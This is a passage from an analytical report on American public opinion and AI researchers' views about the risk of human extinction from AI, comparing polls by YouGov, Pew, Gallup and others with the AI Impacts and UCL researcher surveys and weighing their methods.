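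| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three of the likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | Nuclear war, 55% |
| Puck, July 2026 | The two biggest issues facing the country | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | Any number of issues important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

### Worries about AI that come before extinction

Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI itself. In a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation said its research had found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. A safety group has little reason to invent evidence that its main cause is unpopular, but Seismic wants the movement to communicate differently, and evidence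 that the old message has failed would strengthen its case.

Other pollsters' results fit Seismic's ranking. YouGov's early 2026 survey found twice as many people concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and privacy as about technology ending the human race. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities thought AI would put their personal information at risk. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that in an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 63% said AI hurts people's privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation in the United States.

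Only 30% of those voters said AI hurts their own lives, and 43% said it makes no difference to them. People also worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In August 2025, 62% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22% of those in work were very or fairly worried about its impact on their current job. By September 2026, workers' worry about their own jobs was growing. In Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

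In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune published on 8 October 2026, 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. This can be consistent with Seismic's ranking, because respondents could rate both aims highly without choosing between them. Human control also covers much more than survival, including who decides on a loan or fires a weapon. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* to the reporters, but his first concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs such as his own.

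AI data centres have become an election issue in their own right. EconoTimes reports that 72% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

Electricity is part of the dispute. The US Energy Information Administration expected power demand from the commercial sector, which includes data centres, to grow by 2.8% in 2027. Opponents of a local data centre may be worried about their bills, noise or water use, and may have no view on superintelligence.

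### Why a common fear can have a low priority

The simplest explanation is that people can express concern about AI in a survey without ranking it against anything else, whereas choosing it as a top issue means leaving out another. Rethink Priorities tried to address this by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects of any kind. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. In a YouGov poll shortly before, 46% had said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. So more people expressed concern about human extinction than worried more than a little about AI in daily life. Rethink Priorities did not ask about daily worry over other subjects, though, and people may not worry much about nuclear war from day to day either.

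Answers given with little thought can't be the whole explanation, because people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely also tended to worry more about AI and to support a pause in its development. Worry was even more strongly linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggested that job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may think about them more because they can plan for them.

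Some people might instead hide their fear because it sounds unhinged. To check for this, the researchers asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said so themselves. A few respondents might have hidden their fear, or people might have overestimated how afraid others were.

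People also have less reason to act now on a distant danger. In the 2023 survey, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. If the same ratio applied to The Argument's 27%, about 11% of voters would have expected extinction within a decade, still far more than the roughly 2% who expected it and gave AI priority. People may have come to expect extinction sooner since 2023, in which case its distance would explain even less of the gap.

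Climate change shows a similar pattern. In YouGov's survey, 34% of respondents put it among the most likely causes of extinction, but only 6% of Puck's respondents put the environment and climate change among the two biggest issues. For AI the figures were 16% and 4%. The comparison is rough, because different people answered the two surveys almost a year apart, but it suggests that threats to the whole species, not just AI, generally rank low on lists of political issues.

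Some people may also stop treating a danger as a priority once they conclude they are powerless against it, though this is harder to test. Theusch told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Elections gave such people little way to act on their fear, because a voter who sees no difference between the parties on an issue has no reason to base a vote on it, however frightening it is. In Fox's April poll, Balara found voters almost evenly divided over which party would handle AI better, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

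Most adults call it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, which suggests the public is not fully fatalistic, since people would be unlikely to say this if they thought nobody could control AI. Local data centres, where residents can object to a particular building, also mattered to many voters. That fits the idea that people care more about an issue when they can act on it, but a nearby data centre also affects residents directly, so this example can't show which of the two explains their concern.

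The last explanation is that other problems crowd out AI. In May, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reported that large problems were already competing for the public's attention. Health costs were especially concrete, since subsidies that had helped 22 million people buy insurance expired at the end of 2025. The health research group KFF estimated that subsidised customers would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan. When people can choose only two issues, such costs leave little room for AI, and Puck's top five issues took about two thirds of all the choices.

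AP-NORC's October question let people count AI as important to their vote without dropping another issue. If crowding were the only reason for AI's low rank, nearly everyone worried about AI should have included it. Only 35% did, although 73% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks earlier were concerned about AI and human survival. If both figures held for the same population, at least 38% of adults were concerned about survival but did not count AI as important to their vote. Crowding therefore explains some of the gap but leaves much of it unexplained.

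Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. They noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Jain compared the situation with the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed beforehand that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. If Jain is right, the low priority voters give the danger today doesn't reliably predict what they would do after a visible disaster.

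### Whether the gap narrowed after September 2026

Polls taken after the warnings of September 2026 show no clear sign that the warnings turned any of this general concern into a priority. The economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's October list of issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Fifty percent of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and 50% said the same of health care (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*). In Pew's October survey, 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

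PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the AP's poll of voters on election day, 3 November, about 4 in 10 called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI. Two weeks later, Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that 86% of voters wanted bringing down costs to be among the new Congress's highest priorities, while 71% said the same of ending the war and 55% of reining in ICE.

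AP-NORC's 35% is the most direct figure for AI after September, but it's hard to compare with the earlier ones. As a rough guide, health care was a top-two issue for 13% of likely voters in July and important to the votes of 69% of adults in October. AI had about half of health care's share in October, so it could easily still have been a top-two issue for only a few percent. A change of format can easily interfere with such comparisons. For example, until June 2025, YouGov's long-running tracker, *most important issues facing the us*, had people rate every issue and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since then it has shown them the whole list at once.

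A modest rise in AI's share could have gone unnoticed anyway. Given Puck's sample size and weighting, a result of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and a second poll of the same kind would need to find more than 6% before chance became an unlikely explanation. Such a poll would probably have detected a doubling to 8%, which would still have left AI well below health care. The number of worried people may also have grown in September, in which case the gap between breadth and salience could have stayed the same or widened even as AI became a higher priority.

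## How the fear has changed, and how it differs between groups and countries

In April 2026, 45% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, almost the same share as three years earlier. The share had dropped by about ten points in between, then recovered. From 2023 to September 2026, worry rose sharply among liberals but not among conservatives.

### YouGov's question since 2023

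These figures come from YouGov's recurring question about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

| When | Who answered | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | | | 36% |
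| March 2025 | US public | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The wording barely changed. Some polls covered all adults and others only adult citizens, but the two groups overlap heavily.

The first poll in April 2023 might have steered people towards worry, because the extinction question came after one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and a quote from the pause letter warning of "profound risks". After feedback on this, YouGov ran a second poll that dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question after the one on extinction. It also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The total was again 46%, so reminding people of the letter just before the question made no visible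 difference, although both groups could have read about it in the news.

Some of the 46% worried about many things. One in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, and a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than for AI alone, even though the general question covers AI. According to YouGov, mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to express concern.

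*How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) puts the low point at 36%, in late 2024. The April 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points. If the late 2024 poll had the same margin, a gap of more than about 5.4 points between them would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the actual gap is 9 points. The rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) is only just large enough. The one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is far too small to distinguish from chance.

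However, fewer people are now unconcerned. YouGov's *possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race* (2023) found that 47% were not very or not at all concerned in November 2023, assuming that it lists the answers in the usual order. YouGov's *Survey* (2026) put the figure at 38% in April 2026. The concerned share grew by only two points, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%.

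### Whether the worry followed the money

Worry fell between April 2023 and late 2024, while advocates' cumulative spending, which Weiss-Blatt puts at more than $1 billion in total, could only rise. If the spending had produced the worry, the two should have grown together.

Someone who shares Sacks's view could reply that publicity matters more than accumulated spending, and that the two open letters of 2023 got more publicity than anything advocates did the following year. That would fit the dip, but the size of the donations would then explain little, because an open letter costs almost nothing to write and reporters cover it for free.

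The worry grew again from late 2024 to April 2026, and advocates may well have been spending more. AI systems also became more capable, more people used them, and companies built more data centres. The series has only four readings, so any of these trends would match the rise in worry about equally well. It also can't show what effect the first letter had, because YouGov's first poll came shortly after it.

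News events can change opinion much faster than a growing budget can. Coxon's warning appeared on Tuesday 8 September 2026. A day later, Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site in Humboldt County, California, polled its readers in *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026). Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes how Molly Kinder saw warnings from AI insiders on social media after dropping her children off at school, and stopped abruptly in the street. Warnings can spread this way without an advertising budget, though advocates may have helped.

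### General unease about AI

Pew Research Center asks a broader question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

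Concern jumped between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT spread rapidly and the open letters about AI risk appeared. Pew's figures can't be used to separate the two influences. Concern stopped growing in Pew's surveys after 2023, even though the advocacy groups continued their work.

General unease about AI differs from fear of AGI. Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe or machines that are smarter than people, so someone could answer "more concerned" because of fake videos, cheating in schools or a lost job. The two kinds of worry have also changed by different amounts. Between 2023 and 2024, Pew's figure fell by one point, while the share worried about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by seven points from its November level and ten from its April level.

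Gallup's figures look more like YouGov's. In its surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). People may therefore have become calmer about AI in general for a while, including about extinction. Even in 2026, a majority (52%) said AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

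The University of Pennsylvania's two surveys of 2026 found that expectations about AI's impact did not worsen between late winter and summer. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports. Most of the same people took part both times, so the surveys were well able to detect changes in opinion like this one.

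In the same surveys, people said how they expected AI to affect 13 areas of life. They were most pessimistic about privacy (69% expected a negative effect), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%), all of which AI can damage without being as capable as a human. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

Many people expect both harm and benefit from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both.

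### Younger and older adults

Young adults have become much more negative about AI, but less worried that it will end humanity. Older people have become more worried about extinction. The table compares YouGov's question on extinction with Pew's on concern and excitement.

| Age | Concerned about extinction, April 2023 | Concerned about extinction, April 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2023 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
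|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 43% | 42% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 44% | 61% | 59% |

In YouGov's 2023 polling, people under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 or over to be concerned about extinction by AI. By April 2026, the two groups were equally likely to be concerned. The 2026 sample included only 282 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 or over, so each figure could be off by 7 to 9 points. The changes of 17 and 14 points are still probably too large to be due to chance. Some young people may have become uncertain rather than reassured, since 22% of them were not sure in 2026 and only 8% were not concerned at all.

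Gallup found the same shift against AI among young adults. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought it did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In the same age group, 41% now have no trust at all that businesses will use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier.

Concern about jobs is the most likely reason. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a similar rise, from 62% to 75% in one year. Concern about the environment also contributes. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on environmental protection, compared with 35% of those 65 and over.

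Among people under 30, hostility to AI grew while fear of extinction shrank, so a news story about their growing hostility is weak evidence that they fear AGI.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, the 19-point rise among them would add about 5 points to the national figure.

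Much of this gap may be recent. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned, and the difference between the two parties could easily be due to chance. But party is not the same as ideology, and liberals may already have been more worried than other Democrats. A few weeks earlier, when YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*.

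A YouGov poll taken on 18–21 September found a much wider partisan gap on AI's risks in general. In it, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

The change of government probably explains part of the divergence. In late 2024, before President Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers University found that confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had hardly moved. People judging AI by who is in charge of it would produce these opposite shifts, which are hard to explain by a campaign of warnings.

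Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, by October 2026, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told them that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". A Democrat who agrees with her has a new reason to expect a bad outcome, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed.

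Advocates' warnings may still have mattered, for example if liberals saw more of them or believed them more readily. Conservatives might have become more worried if their own president had not been reassuring them. But conservatives' worry in September 2026 was at its 2023 level, despite three years of campaigning and that month's warnings.

The parties differ less on what to do. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

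Concern differs little by sex or education. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 45% of men and 46% of women were concerned about extinction, as were 43% of people with a college degree and 46% of those without. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to be *very* concerned (25% and 27%, against 14%), but the poll included only about 150 people from each of those two groups, so the true difference could be much smaller.

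Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI, ranging from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, and found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. Its model, which predicted how concerned people were from their characteristics, explained 8% of the variation between them. The other 92% came from things the model didn't capture, such as personality, experience and chance. These results don't contradict YouGov's finding about extinction, because they cover a wider range of concerns, but they make it unlikely that any single social group holds most of the general worry.

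### People who use AI and people who don't

In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so general anxiety alone does not explain the gap. Nanji reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, 13 points more than the public as a whole.

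AI users are more optimistic than non-users about the technology's general effects. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month.

Both patterns could be true of the same people. Someone who uses AI every day may come to think it is powerful enough to cure diseases or get out of control. Someone who finds it useless may dislike it for wasting electricity but see no way it could kill anyone. Age probably explains some of the 2023 result too, because young adults were then the most worried about extinction and are more likely to use AI. Young adults are no longer the most worried, so the difference between users and non-users may have shrunk.

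Disliking AI can also lead people to stop using it. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54%. If some unhappy users stopped using AI, non-users as a group would have become more negative even if nobody changed their opinion.

Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference to how worried people are. In YouGov's survey on technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

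### China and the United States

Sacks's evidence against the advocates was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% of Americans, saw more benefit than harm in AI. These figures don't measure fear of AGI, and most American critics of AI seem to be thinking of jobs or privacy. The American figure also depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Gallup let people answer that the good and harm were equal, only 9% of Americans said that AI did more good than harm. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 31% expected positive effects on society, and 45% of people in the Wisconsin survey thought that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person. Many Chinese respondents might also have chosen a middle answer if they had been offered one.

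Fear of extinction is too rare in the United States to account for the whole gap with China. In June 2025, when YouGov last asked before Sacks made his argument, 16% of Americans were very concerned about it. Even if advocates had caused all of that worry, and all of those people would otherwise have seen more benefit than harm, the American figure would rise from 39% to at most 55%, still 28 points below China's. Adding everyone who was *somewhat* concerned would bring it to 82%, but only if none of the concerned were already among the 39%. That is very unlikely, because many people expect both great benefits and great dangers from AI.

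A fairer test would be to ask the same question in countries that resemble the United States but have few AI safety groups. If people there are just as worried, American advocates can't be the main cause. Britain is a poor choice because ControlAI campaigns there and the same English-language warnings reach people in both countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry after the warnings of September 2026, which could be explained by a campaign, a frightening news story or both.

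Researchers have rarely studied fear of AGI across countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found AGI "almost absent" from those based on data. Only about a tenth of the studies compared several countries, while 28% were about the United States and 8% about China.

Trust in institutions is the best supported of the rival explanations for the gap. Biały and colleagues' review found that people's trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. Someone who expects the government to control companies and share out the gains has less reason to fear a new technology. The American parties traded places after 2024, which also supports this explanation because both sides lived in the same country and could hear the same advocates. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trusted companies even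 somewhat to use AI responsibly.

Income is a weaker explanation, because richer Americans are more positive about AI than poorer ones. If people in rich countries were sceptical because they had more to lose, the reverse should be true. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 44% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 expected AI to have positive effects on society, compared with 24% of those below $50,000. People with degrees were also more positive than those without, by 42% to 25%. Online panels in poorer countries often contain too many educated city dwellers. If the Chinese sample did too, and educated people in China are also more positive about AI, the 83% figure for China overstates how positive the population is.

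Expectations of growth may matter more than income. People who have seen new technology make their families richer within a generation have good reason to expect the same of AI. By contrast, 71% of Americans in Pew's June 2026 survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require asking people in both countries about their economic prospects as well as AI.

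Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. They show a random half of the sample several harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half sees the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "AI will do more harm than good". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with, but the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree. If this estimate were much higher than the share who agree when asked directly, caution in answering would explain part of the gap between China and the United States.

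## What AI researchers and forecasters say

Many AI researchers, not only a few famous ones, are concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In an October 2023 survey, about 1,000 people who had published in leading AI venues gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But few researchers name extinction as their biggest worry when asked, and forecasters with good track records have put the risk far lower than AI specialists have.

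Individual experts disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Some researchers who are little known outside the field give estimates far above Hubinger's 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Only surveys can show how common each view is.

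### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 took part, or 15% of those with working addresses.

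Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. They divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Each also got one of three randomly chosen questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

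| Outcome whose probability people estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of such machines is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

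The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. On the question about long-run effects, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the extremely bad outcome, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. On the other three questions, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%. The 51% must come from the question about losing control, because only that question had a median of 10%. The popular claim that about half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction therefore holds for only one of the four questions, and only if "extinction" includes permanent disempowerment.

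Of these people, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The open letters of 2023 can't have created this level of concern, because it predates them. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* found a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, the same as in 2016. (Another research team had found 2% on a similar question.) Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the letters were widely covered in the news, the mean for that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean on the general question about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. Advocates may have influenced researchers before 2016, but the letters, their most famous campaign, had no visible effect on these answers.

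AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Advocates and their critics still usually argue about the 2023 figures, although the technology has changed a great deal since. In 2023, for example, the respondents' combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Three years later OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, and Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* headline in which a mathematician complains that the company has "annihilated my field of research".

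### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Critics argue that nobody can know the probability of human extinction, so estimates of it are made up. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking researchers for such estimates treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. They also argue that this format hides how uncertain researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

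Some of the survey's own results support the critics. Extinction caused by humans losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused extinction in general. Yet the mean answer to the control question was 3.2 points higher than the mean answer to the general one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.3 points between random groups of these sizes. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, as it did when YouGov asked the public about the end of the human race with and without mentioning AI.

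The researchers were even less consistent about timing. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain why the dates for two such similar events were almost 70 years apart.

An experiment by another team found a far larger effect. The team asked college graduates about extinction in the ordinary way and also after giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. When people saw the examples and gave their answers as odds of "1 in X", their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower. If AI researchers reacted the same way, an estimate of 5% could fall to something like one in ten million.

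In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace doubts that respondents would enter 5% if they meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers can't all stand for tiny fractions. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, although they are the most likely to have compared AI with other rare dangers.

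Grace argues that surveying AI researchers is worthwhile even if their estimates are inaccurate. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. Thousands of researchers' guesses can refute that claim even if each guess is poor. Policymakers also have to act on some view of the future, and ignoring a risk relies on a guess as much as regulating it does.

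This defence supports the claim that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't justify treating 5% as a measured risk, like an insurer's estimate of the chance of a house fire. Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction.

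### Who chose to answer

The most common criticism of the survey concerns the 85% who did not reply. A reader commenting on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar doubts, including from the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who questioned who answers such invitations and which conferences AI Impacts had left out.

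Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The Harvard question differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because people who already feared AI were more likely to attend.

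To avoid attracting people with a particular interest in AI risk, AI Impacts described the survey's topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also paid respondents $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many respondents could have been committed AI safety researchers.

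AI Impacts also found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment among people who had thought about those effects only "a little" or "very little". This is strong evidence against the objection that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, since someone who has thought little about a subject is unlikely to have taken part because of it. But it also strengthens the second objection, because someone who has barely considered a question and answers 5% is probably making up a number on the spot.

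Non-response could make these percentages badly wrong, but the concern would still extend beyond a handful of celebrities. Even on the implausible assumption that all of the missing 85% would have given the extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving it at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 6%, or about 1,000 published researchers.

### What researchers name when nobody mentions extinction

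In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI to take a survey. Of these, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The UCL team read the answers and assigned each one to up to three of 51 categories.

Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) were concerned about existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who were concerned about AI hype.

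In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. Karanam adds that 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group (4.0%) worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. Several smaller categories also overlap with fear of AGI: superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five categories, including existential risk, add up to 12%. Since one answer could fall into several categories, between 4% and 12% of researchers named at least one of these worries.

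Doubts about non-response apply even more strongly to this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started. The 4,260 people in their analysis were 4.3% of those invited, and none were paid to take part. The researchers acknowledge that people who enjoy answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field. Critics who dismiss the AI Impacts survey because only 15% replied can't rely on UCL's 3% finding without explaining why a lower response rate is acceptable there.

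### How 3% and "about half" can both be true

The same group of people could produce both results, even though they seem contradictory. Among 100 researchers who think like AI Impacts' respondents, between 41 and 51 would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. But a person who says 10% still expects that humanity will probably be fine.

If the same 100 people were asked for the one thing that worries them most, they would weigh extinction against all their other worries, including fraud and fake videos, which they have already seen. Someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance, feel certain that criminals will misuse AI, and truthfully answer "misuse". If three or four of the 100 name existential risk, and all of them belong to the group who gave it at least 10%, then 7–8% of that group named it. The others in the group haven't contradicted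 themselves, because how likely a catastrophe is and what worries them most are different questions.

The UCL survey reached a different group, which included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, and took place some nine months later. But the AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within one sample. Its respondents, whose median estimate for the chance of extinction was 5%, also put misinformation at the top of a list of concerns. Of those respondents, 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next 30 years, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

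A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fraud or fake news. Researchers who believed the 5% estimate and ranked dangers by expected deaths would nearly all name extinction as the greatest danger. So they either rank dangers some other way or don't quite believe their own estimates.

Both are probably true to some extent. People seldom rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm, and voters who think extinction is likely also mostly put other issues first. But a number that someone produced in a few seconds may well have little connection with what they worry about. UCL's result is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking. It doesn't show that the other 97% consider extinction impossible, because nobody asked them whether it was possible.

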